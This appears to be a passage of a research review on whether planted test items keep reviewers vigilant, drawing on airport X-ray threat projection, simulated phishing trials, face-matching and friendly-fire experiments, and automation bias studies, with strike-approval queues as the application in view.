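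It is also an overstatement to say that TIP scores "predicted" covert test results, because the researchers averaged each screener's TIP results from the six months before a test and the six months after it. The airport discussed every test result with the screeners involved, so a failure could have made someone more careful with later TIP images. That would probably weaken the correlation, so it is unlikely to have produced it. Earlier, Mitroff and colleagues (2017) had found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

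The hit rate was higher for seeds than for real objects, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to find 90% of real threats. TIP scores are more useful for ranking screeners than for estimating how many weapons get through.

Covert tests can give inflated results too. According to GAO, the TSA hired a contractor in 2015 to repeat its local covert tests at 40 airports, and at most of them screeners did worse than in the earlier tests. The agency suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding people screeners would not recognise.

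### Whether seeds improve the detection of real threats

TSA's 2009 web page *Threat Image Projection* said that the projected threats kept officers focused and attentive. In 2017 the agency analysed several months of results and told GAO that TIP was effective for vigilance but not much help in designing training. But results on projected threats cannot show how many real weapons the same screeners would have missed without the projections.

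The rising hit rates at the European airport have the same weakness. All the screeners there worked with seeds, so there was no comparison group without them, and the airport might have improved its training or hiring in the meantime. The link between TIP scores and covert test results does not show that screeners learn from TIP either, because a skilled screener could do well on both without having learned anything from TIP.

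Researchers often cite Cutler and Paddock (2009), a conference paper titled *Use of threat image projection (TIP) to enhance security performance*. Buser and colleagues cite it for TIP's aims and general benefits, but they report no measured gain in finding real threats, either from this paper or from any other study.

The better-controlled evidence comes from experiments with many more targets, such as those on new American screeners and on students who searched among probes. The radiologists' seeds were about as rare as those in the sparsest TIP systems and may have helped little. Unlike screeners, however, the radiologists were not told when they missed a seed, and their misses did not count against them. Immediate feedback and the prospect of retraining could plausibly make sparse seeds work better at airports, but this is a guess, and researchers have tested these two features of TIP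 the least.

An airport could test directly whether TIP helps screeners find real objects by switching it off for some randomly chosen weeks and sending testers through with real objects in all weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80% in the share of objects found, it would need about 1,100 tests with TIP on and 1,100 with it off, nearly twice as many as the European airport's analysis covered in four years. The TSA could have run that many, since GAO reports that it ran about 6,500 covert tests a year.

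TIP was off on some of the TSA's new machines, which gave the agency an accidental chance to compare screening with and without it. But those machines also differed from the ones with TIP on, and the comparison would have relied on the local covert tests that the agency later found unreliable.

### Images that look artificial

Seeds might also train screeners to spot the projection instead of the weapon. The software adds an image of a bomb to the X-ray image of a bag without accounting for the other contents, so the bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an angle when everything around it is neatly packed.

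In a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 TIP images from an airport. The sample deliberately included extra images that had been missed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 24% of the airport's TIP images had a visible flaw in the position or angle of the threat. An estimated 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no smuggler would put it, and 34% had at least one of these problems.

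Most of the problems occurred with loose items in trays. When the software projected the threat among shoes, keys or jackets, 65% of the images had a flaw or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when the threat was projected into a bag or suitcase. The raters could report only what they consciously noticed, and few had seen many real bombs on an X-ray screen, so they may have missed subtler signs.

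In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether the flaws made threats easier to find by showing the same 600 images to 83 other screeners. Each screener saw 150 of them with the threat, mixed with 450 images without one. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the flaws from that of other features, such as how much of the threat lay behind other objects.

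Screeners were no better at finding threats that seemed to pass through another object, perhaps because they had to notice the threat before they could see that its position was impossible. They found threats at an odd angle more often, by about 6.5 percentage points. Since about one image in six had this flaw, removing it everywhere would raise the share of missed seeds at the airport only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The researchers did not change the angles themselves, so this estimate depends on the model's assumptions about which features affect which, but it suggests that screeners mostly look for weapons and not for signs of projection.

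The kind of bag distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out images of bags with few or simple contents, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so finding 88% of seeds at this airport could correspond to finding under 80% of well-hidden weapons. That is close to the 79% in the covert tests, but the figures come from separate studies and may agree by coincidence.

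Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more of the threats into bags that are at least moderately full. This would also make the flaws rarer, since only 6% of images of such bags had one. They would still project some threats into trays and simple bags, because screeners who never saw one there might stop looking. Screeners could also learn to give up too soon if the library were full of obvious guns, as participants did after early finds in the eye-tracking experiments on quitting.

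### Bags that seem safe after a message

A seed can also make a bag seem safer than it is. After the screener finds the pistol, a message tells her that it was a test, and the same bag reappears on the screen without it. She may feel that she has already dealt with this bag and give it only a glance. She may also have stopped searching when she noticed the pistol, and so not yet have checked the rest of the contents. Airports tell screeners to inspect the bag again for this reason, but the TIP record contains only the answer to the seed and does not show how carefully they reinspect the bag.

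This danger is limited because few bags contain both a seed and a weapon. If American checkpoints projected threats into 2.9% of bags, about 190 of the 6,678 firearms that the TSA found in 2024 would have been in bags with a seed.

The message that there was no seed could do more harm, since it can appear for any of the other weapons. Buser and colleagues mention this worry, which goes back to a 2009 paper by Schwaninger. A screener who meets threats only through TIP may take the message to mean that the bag is harmless. If 15% of seeds are guns, the insertion rate is 2.9% and one item in 300,000 contains a real firearm, she would see about 1,300 fictional guns for each real one. When she presses the button for a real gun and learns that it was not a test, she may conclude from experience that she was mistaken.

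The rules still require staff to examine the bag further after such an alarm, and a proper search should find the gun. Buser and colleagues also recommend frequent covert tests, so that screeners expect to come across real objects. But the average screener in the analysis had only two or three such tests over the four years of data.

Another remedy would be to delay the message until somebody had searched the bag. But the software would have to delay it for test images too, because otherwise a screener who saw no message would know that the gun was real. Staff would end up searching bags for guns that the software had added to the X-ray image.

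## Simulated phishing: harmful items inserted where people usually accept

Many employers insert harmless imitations of phishing emails among their staff's real messages, roughly as airports insert test items into X-ray images. A phishing email is a fraudulent message that tries to get its reader to click on a link, open an attachment or enter a password. An imitation might say, for example, that the vacation policy has changed. If someone clicks, the software records it and usually opens a web page that explains the trick.

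Simulated phishing is a closer civilian counterpart to an approval queue than baggage screening is. A screener looks for an object in a picture, while an email reader responds to a request. Nearly all such requests at work are genuine, and people usually comply. The sender of a fraudulent email requests the same click as a genuine sender, and the reader may have to check a dull detail, such as the sender's address, to tell the emails apart. An operator might likewise have to check the date of the intelligence before approving a strike.

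Large field studies suggest that simulated phishing is better for measuring how often people accept something harmful than for reducing how often they do.

### When attacks are rare

Two laboratory experiments disagree about whether people miss more phishing emails when such emails are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the emails. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The same thing could happen in an approval queue if analysts weed out most invalid nominations before an operator sees them.

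However, the experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each person in the 1% group would have received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, that group's result depends on about 33 attack emails.

In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with a larger set of real emails. Prevalence was 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%, and the groups did not differ significantly in misses, sensitivity or criterion. That doesn't rule out an effect, since people at 1% again had very few attacks to miss. Research on other kinds of search makes an effect in email plausible, but these two experiments don't establish whether there is one.

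### Whether the lesson helps

*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still describes the value of this training as hotly debated. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly chose which employees got a lesson.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight test emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email completely, for example by entering a password, and the other half saw no such page.

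The half with the training page did worse, falling for 2,730 emails (about 4.6%), compared with 2,155 (3.7%) in the other half. These totals include first mistakes, which people made before they had seen any lesson, so repeated mistakes are a better guide. Those were also more common in the training half, where 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

Answers to a questionnaire suggest one possible reason. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire. It resembles the worry that screeners relax about a bag once a message tells them the gun was a test.

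A warning at the top of the email seemed to help much more. Employees clicked on about 10% of test emails without a warning and between 3% and 4% of those with one. But the company put these warnings only on test emails, so staff could have learned that a warning meant the email was a test.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a similar trial with 19,789 staff of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Staff received one test email in each of eight months in 2023. A fifth of them saw only an error page if they clicked, and the rest saw one of four kinds of lesson. Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of people clicked in the group without lessons and 12% in the groups with lessons, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The improvement was statistically significant but of little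 practical use.

One reason is that only people who click get the lesson. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, so most people in the "trained" groups had at first received no training. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

People who had completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click on a later test than those who had left one unfinished. They may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a static page, which they only had to read, did no better than those who closed it. But careful people might also differ from others in which lessons they finish, so only a trial that got everyone to complete the lesson could settle the question.

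A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), sent three test emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks to find out which part of the practice works. Employees who got a lesson after a mistake did somewhat better on later tests than a control group, but those who got only a warning about the consequences of failing again did at least as well. Even the employees who were easiest to fool told interviewers that the lesson contained nothing new or useful. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, and that people fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention, even when they know what to look for. Neither compulsory lessons for the most susceptible employees nor rewards for reporting brought significant improvement. A lesson that arrived the next day worked about as well as an immediate one.

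The newest of these trials tested training given in advance. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training, and then sent each of them one test email. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked or reported the email. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so at a click rate of about 10%, chance could move its result by nearly three percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

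The control groups in all four trials also received test emails, so the trials show how much a lesson adds to the tests, but not whether the tests themselves made people more careful. An employer could find out by sending no tests to some staff for a year and then sending the same few test emails to everyone.

The tests were also sparse. Someone who receives 50 emails a day gets about 1,000 in a working month, so one test a month is one seed in 1,000 items. The European airport in the analysis of screeners' scores inserted seeds about 30 times as often. If seeds work mainly by making harmful items seem less rare, one test email a month is unlikely to help much.

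### What a click measures

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the lessons did. The table gives click rates for five of the emails at UC San Diego Health. The last column shows the average for the four groups that got lessons.

| Subject of the test email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
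| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The hospital could have cut its click rate from 31% to 2% by sending the password email instead of the one about vacations, without anyone becoming more careful. A falling click rate is therefore weak evidence of greater care unless the emails stay equally hard to recognize or a control group receives the same ones. The same would be true if operators in an approval queue refused more and more of the seeds.

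Employers can estimate to some extent how hard a simulated phishing email will be to spot before they send it. Rozema and Davis had security staff rate each email on the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on how many visible clues an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the emails rated easy and 15.0% of those rated hard. The kind of clue may matter less. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 clues of five kinds on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.22% of whom clicked. Preliminary survey results suggested no difference in clicking between the five kinds.

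A single person's record is harder to interpret than a whole organisation's. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once and 3.5% clicked at least four times. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, the figures for a typical set of eight emails would have been about 66% and less than 1%, so some people evidently do click more readily than others. But eight tests are far too few to identify most of them. Hundreds of people avoided seven test emails and then fell for the eighth, and airports need a couple of hundred seeds for a dependable score.

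*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined repeat clicking in 17 rounds of simulated phishing tests on 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. This could mean some people are always easier to fool, or that clicking and seeing the lesson that follows changes what a person does next. After adjusting for differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and its lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

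They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, but this follows only if the true figure is near the lower estimate. If it is near the upper estimate, their adjustments explain less than half of the pattern. Everyone who clicked also got a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the lesson. Neither estimate suggests that the two together made people safer on average.

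Repeat clicking was most common when two successive emails used the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. An earlier click raised the chance of another by about 11 percentage points on the upper estimate when the tactics were identical, compared with four when the emails shared none. An operator who approves a nomination with outdated intelligence might therefore be especially likely to approve the next one like it, even after learning of the mistake.

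### Tip-offs, false reports and resentment

Employees who spot a test may tell their colleagues, which makes the click rate look better than it should. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a company randomly split its staff into 30 groups, partly so that people in the same department would be less likely to warn one another. But in a real attack, the employer wants such warnings. Rozema and Davis looked at each test email within each training group and found that in 36% to 55% of cases, somebody reported the email before anyone else had fallen for it. A test that prevents colleagues from talking measures individuals more accurately but doesn't measure this protection.

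Tests could also make people report too much. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) warns that needless reports cost money and may eventually make staff less willing to report anything. In the 15-month trial, 68% of reports were correct, but that figure appears to include reports of the company's own tests. Of the 7,191 other emails that staff reported, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 1,289 (about 18%) were malicious.

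The tests probably did not cause these false reports. Another 6,300 employees had the reporting button but were not in the trial, and they reported nearly three times as much real mail per person as the participants. This comparison is crude, because the two groups may have had different jobs. The company could tolerate the mistakes because software sorted the reports and human administrators had to decide on only 689 of them in 15 months. Checking a wrongly refused strike would take a person more time, and the delay could matter.

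Staff reactions vary. Ho and colleagues summarise interview studies in which employees said they liked the exercises for testing their knowledge and keeping them alert, though people who volunteer for such interviews may be more favourable than their colleagues. Other studies found that employees felt more stressed, less confident in their ability to cope, and fatigued by constant reminders. Lain and colleagues (2024) mention employees who feel judged or ashamed after failing, and note that people who dislike the tests might fail them on purpose. An operator could protest in the same way by refusing or approving everything that looked like a seed.

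A test can also disrupt real work. During the 15-month trial, the company planned a ninth email that imitated a fraudulent request in its chief executive's name, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion.

### Where email differs from strike approval

Most people who receive test emails have no special training in spotting fraud, and looking for it distracts them from their real work. Deciding whether to approve a strike is the operator's job, and armed forces can require training and practice first. Operators might therefore catch more seeds than office workers do and pay more attention to explanations of the ones they miss. But training alone is unlikely to be enough, given how many inserted cancers the specialist radiologists missed.

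Office workers also don't have to inspect each email. They can leave it unopened, which is safe and counts as passing the test. At the university, staff opened only 35% of the test emails in the rounds that tracked opening. The overall click rate was 12.5%, so perhaps a third of the people who opened an email clicked its link. An operator has to answer every nomination, so a low click rate among office workers is no reason to expect few wrong approvals. He might also approve a nomination without opening the file, whereas an office worker normally has to open an email before clicking its link.

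Finally, weeks or months pass between test emails, so any effect of a reminder has time to fade. An operator who handles dozens of nominations a day could meet a seed every shift, so the small benefits in the email trials don't rule out a larger benefit from frequent seeds. But an operator who approves dozens of similar nominations in a row also has more opportunity to start approving out of habit than someone whose emails arrive between other tasks.

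## Experiments in which the rare correct answer is to refuse

Some laboratory tasks resemble strike approval more closely than email does, because people have to decide on every case. They check identity cards that nearly always belong to the person presenting them, decide whether to shoot at figures who are nearly always enemies, or decide whether to follow a machine's advice. Psychologists have varied how often people should refuse a card or hold their fire, and when refusal is rarely correct, people usually wrongly accept the card or shoot more often. The task with machine advice is the most like a modern approval queue, but very few experiments have varied how often the advice is wrong.

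### Faces that rarely fail to match

A border guard compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph and almost always finds that they match. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) imitated this job by showing people a face beside an identity card and asking whether both photographs showed the same person. The share of mismatches that people missed roughly doubled when mismatches were rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that it rose from 25% when half the pairs were mismatched to nearly 50% when 10% were, while *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* reports a rise from 20% to 45%.

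These participants had no time limit. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) add in *You shall not pass* that people in this line of experiments kept accepting rare mismatches even after warnings about their mistakes, instructions to deliberate and a chance to reconsider. A chance to reconsider had removed well over half of the misses when people searched for rare tools, so accidental responses probably explain a much smaller share of the errors here.

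*When experience does not promote expertise* reports that bursts of frequent mismatches did not remove the bias either. A similar burst of frequent weapons had helped Wolfe's volunteers find guns and knives, possibly because they had been missing items they never looked at, whereas a person who compares two faces has already looked at everything there is to see. She has to decide whether eight years and a different camera could explain why the nose is narrower on the card. An operator who compares two pictures of a building taken a year apart has a similar decision to make. Seeds might help less with such judgements than with finding a knife that the searcher would otherwise not look at.

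Some experiments found no effect of rarity. In one by Bindemann and colleagues, people judged 50 pairs of faces, the last of which was always a mismatch. Some people had seen 24 mismatches before it and others none, but the second group was no more likely to miss it. Weatherford and colleagues object that the two faces in the last pair looked more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, so people who had seen many obvious mismatches may have learned to expect a clearer difference. Weatherford and colleagues also noticed that in the experiments without an effect, people got no feedback after each pair on whether they were right.

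Weatherford and colleagues varied the feedback in two experiments with 83 and 85 students. Each student judged 100 pairs, of which 10, 50 or 90 were mismatched, and got feedback after every answer, only after mistakes, or never. In both experiments, prevalence affected accuracy only among the students who got feedback. Those students got better at judging whichever kind of pair was common and worse at judging the rare kind, so when mismatched pairs were rare, feedback led them to accept more of them.

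Lyu and colleagues later found a similar effect of feedback with coloured dots. Their explanation would apply here too, since many of the messages about mistakes would be about genuine cards that the person had doubted. Papesh, Heisick and Warner also studied feedback in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* (2018), and Weatherford and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that feedback can be useless or even harmful.

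The result without feedback is less certain. Each experiment had nine groups of about nine students, and each person in a low-prevalence group saw only ten fakes, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. In the second experiment, the criterion did shift even without feedback.

Students also became worse at telling fakes from genuine pairs when fakes were rare, whereas the meta-analysis of search experiments found no reliable loss of sensitivity. In an earlier experiment by the same team with photographs taken on the same day, sensitivity (d′) did not change with prevalence. The loss appeared when the photographs were taken months or years apart and the same person could look quite different in each. When valid and invalid cases are hard to tell apart, rarity may therefore reduce people's ability to distinguish them as well as their willingness to refuse.

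Weatherford and colleagues point out that a guard at work is more likely to learn that she wrongly rejected a card than that she wrongly accepted one. A traveller whose genuine card she rejects can prove her wrong with other documents, but she will probably never again see someone whose fake she accepts. Feedback on strike approvals could be lopsided in the same way. If an operator refuses a valid nomination, the commander has good reason to complain, but the operator may never hear that a strike he approved was invalid. The evidence from face matching suggests that such feedback would teach him to refuse less often. Seeds would supply some of the missing feedback if the system told him each time he approved an invalid one.

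Job experience does not seem to keep people from missing rare fakes. The first experiment in *When experience does not promote expertise* compared 24 people who had checked identity cards professionally for at least a year with 54 who had not. Both groups were more likely to accept a fake when fakes were rare. The experiment had only about eight professionals at each level of prevalence, so it could have missed a moderate advantage, but two further experiments had consistent results.

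### Shooting at friends

Unlike comparing faces, the sustained attention to response task requires only a trivial judgement, and the difficulty is in holding back a response. The digits 1 to 9 appear on a screen one at a time, slightly more than a second apart. The person presses a key as quickly as possible for every digit except three, which makes up about 11% of the series. People often press for the three anyway.

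Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, asked whether soldiers might shoot their own side for the same reason. In their first experiment, seven students with little or no experience of firearms carried infrared guns through one floor of a building. Research assistants pointed guns at them, and the students had to shoot those who wore hats (the enemies) and spare those who did not. Each student completed the course with 11%, 50% and 89% enemies.

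The second experiment gave the researchers more control. Thirteen students stood in a corridor while a masked person with a gun stepped into a doorway every four seconds and stayed in view for about a second and a half. A backwards cap meant an enemy, and a forwards cap meant a friend. The same students also did the digit task, pulling a gun's trigger instead of pressing a key.

| Task | Wrong responses when people had to hold back on 11% of cases | Wrong responses when people had to hold back on 89% of cases |
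|---|---|---|
| Walking through the building | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| Figure in the doorway | 32.7% | 1.2% |
| Digits on a screen | 55.4% | 0.3% |

The percentages are the share of friends that people shot at or, for the digits, the share of those calling for no response that people responded to. In all three tasks, people made many more wrong responses when holding back was rarely correct. The figure for the building is based on only about four friends per student, or 28 encounters in all. The figure for the doorway is better evidence because it is based on about 20 friends for each of 13 students.

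The increase may not be gradual. When half the people in the building were friends, the students shot 4.8% of them, hardly more than when nearly everyone was a friend. Wilson and colleagues suggest that firing becomes habitual at some point between 50% and 89% enemies. A queue in which 98% of nominations are valid would be well past that point. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) later tested 30 people with four proportions of items requiring a response, from 50% to 95%. People responded faster as the proportion rose.

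In the doorway task, students fired about 140 milliseconds sooner when most figures were enemies, and those who fired fastest tended to shoot the most friends (the correlation between response time and friendly fire was −0.64). With 13 people this estimate is rough, but the digit task produced a similar one.

### Inattention or haste

Researchers disagree about why people press when the three appears. Some think the monotony makes people's minds wander, so they press without taking in which digit is on the screen. Others think people see the three but have become so ready to press that they cannot stop in time. In 2015, Wilson and colleagues called the first explanation largely discredited, but researchers were still arguing about it in 2024.

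The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people press because their minds have wandered, something has to bring their attention back, but if they press because they respond too quickly, a brief delay might be enough. Several experiments had found that people make fewer mistakes when they have to wait before responding. But supporters of the mind-wandering explanation could reply that the wait gave people's attention time to return while the digit was still visible.

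Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) tried to rule this out in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*. They showed each digit for only 50 milliseconds, about the shortest time in which people can reliably recognise one, and then covered it completely with a pattern. One group responded immediately. Another waited until the lines of the pattern became thinner, 450 milliseconds after the digit had appeared. The delay should not help someone whose mind had wandered during the flash, because the digit would no longer be visible.

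But the delay did help. People who responded immediately wrongly pressed for 38% of the threes, compared with 26% for those who waited. The delay made people less ready to press but did not detectably change their sensitivity. In a reversed version, where they had to press only for the three, they almost never pressed for a wrong digit, with or without the delay.

This is good evidence that haste causes some of the mistakes, but not that it causes all of them. People who waited still got a quarter of the threes wrong. Sensitivity was also much lower in the standard task, with a d′ of about 2.7, than in the reversed one, where it was above 4. The digits were the same, so the usual formula would give similar values for both tasks if the standard one changed only people's readiness to press. William Helton, a long-standing critic of the inattention theory, co-wrote both the shooting study and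 this one, so a test by researchers who support the theory would be valuable.

The result slightly improves the case for a short delay before the "approve" button in an approval queue becomes active. A half-second delay prevented about a third of the mistakes in a task where people already knew the right answer.

But a nomination takes far longer to read than a digit, and an operator who reads each one will rarely start to respond before he has decided. The risk returns if he stops reading, because he can then respond as quickly as he likes. Training might not prevent this. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people made more of these mistakes after practice, and suggest that skilled soldiers could be more prone to them than students because the soldiers respond faster.

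Some evidence suggests that tests like this one are relevant to soldiers. *Examining cognition in action* reports that laboratory tests of attentional control predicted soldiers' performance on simulated combat drills. The researchers expected soldiers who were good at withholding responses on the digit task to do well in a drill where they had to decide whether to shoot. But a drill with instant decisions is more like a firefight than like reviewing a queue of files.

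### Following a machine's advice

The people in these experiments received no advice, whereas an operator asked to approve a strike receives a recommendation in the nomination itself, and may know that software produced it. Experiments on automation bias in military tasks test how far people trust such recommendations, with conflicting results.

An early example is *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004), which discussed decision aids that recommend which missile in flight an operator should redirect to a new target. Cummings warned that people who receive a single computed solution under time pressure tend to accept it without looking for contradictory information. She focused on how much of the decision the interface should leave to the person and did not compare rare machine errors with common ones.

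Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, compared automated aids that recommended what to do with one that only organised the information. Eighteen people used the aids to match friendly units to enemy targets. The automation was right either 80% or 60% of the time. At 80% reliability, a wrong recommendation harmed people's decisions more than a mistake in the organised information did. At 60%, both kinds of mistake harmed decisions.

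This suggests that people check recommendations less when the machine is usually right. However, even the more reliable version was wrong one time in five, which would be a very high share of invalid nominations for a working queue. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites supporting evidence from a review by Lyell and Coiera, which covered experiments where people made more errors of this kind with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If people do check a reliable machine less, seeds could help both by making invalid nominations less rare and by giving operators who regularly catch bad nominations less reason to think the queue is reliable.

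Holbrook and colleagues (2024) report the most worrying result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. People briefly saw images, decided whether they showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially because they gave up many correct judgements.

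### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, whom two of the researchers had surveyed in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each person decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The program attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

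The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds that had advice, right or wrong, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. In rounds with wrong advice, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

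Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible reason. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who don't know the answer have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

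It is also unclear whether the result is specific to machines. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adviser's record had a larger effect on cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a good reputation could also lead them to accept a bad recommendation. The paper's figures for switching are inconsistent. Its text gives overall rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%.

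The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of the easier rounds, but this figure probably doesn't measure distrust. The advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 easier rounds. The researchers counted 229 of those 258 as rejections because the cadet did not switch answers. If the advice had contradicted the cadet in all 229, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten rounds where the advice was right. It is much more likely that in most of the 229 the cadet's first answer was already right.

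### Why the results differ

People may have deferred so much more to the robot than to the AI in the aeroplane task partly because they could not check what the robot told them. The robot's audience had only their memory of a brief, ambiguous image, while people in the easier aeroplane rounds could compare the wings with a guide. An operator would be in a similar position to the cadets if the file contained the evidence, but closer to the robot's audience if it contained little more than the software's conclusion.

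In both experiments, people also gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An operator normally sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent view. The rate could therefore be higher among officers working through a queue than it was among the cadets, even if the officers are just as careful.

Another large experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully.

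This counts against the idea that military personnel automatically approve whatever a machine suggests. But aversion may only lower the criterion for refusal, so that people refuse more nominations without getting better at identifying the ones they should refuse. People may also think harder about a few striking scenarios in a study than about the fiftieth routine nomination of a shift. Reports of wartime practice describe some very quick approvals.

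Checking does not always help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI system was usually but not always correct, and asked them to judge its answers. In one study, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong, and they may have looked mainly for support. In the other study, some people first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. A queue could present the best case against each nomination, but the operator would have to take that case seriously even though it was nearly always weak.

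The table shows how often the advice was wrong in the experiments that reveal this.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Whether the researchers varied this |
|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | 20% or 40% | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues, study with arguments for both answers | 25% | No |
| Holbrook and colleagues | About half the time, because it was random | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | About half the time | No |

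Only the experiment by Rovira and colleagues varied how rare bad advice was, and it had 18 participants. In all four experiments, bad advice was much more common than the 2% or less that an operator might meet. If rarity has the same effect here as in face matching, these experiments underestimate how often people would accept bad advice in a real queue. Some of them may instead overestimate it. For example, people might have followed the random robot less if feedback had shown them how often it was wrong.

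Experiments on face recognition software could fill this gap, because they can combine machine advice with rare mismatches. Most have used mismatches in half of the pairs, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. That paper examined rare mismatches and found that the software helped people detect them but could also bias their decisions.

### Practising with a machine that fails

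If people trust a machine because they have never seen it fail, their instructors could let it fail during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who learned to run a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong.

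The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. This measures unchecked acceptance more directly than an approval rate does, because a person who checks everything and one who checks nothing will both accept a correct diagnosis. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but many still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Following wrong advice was uncommon and the experiment had only 24 participants, so it gives much better evidence about checking than about the mistakes that checking should prevent.

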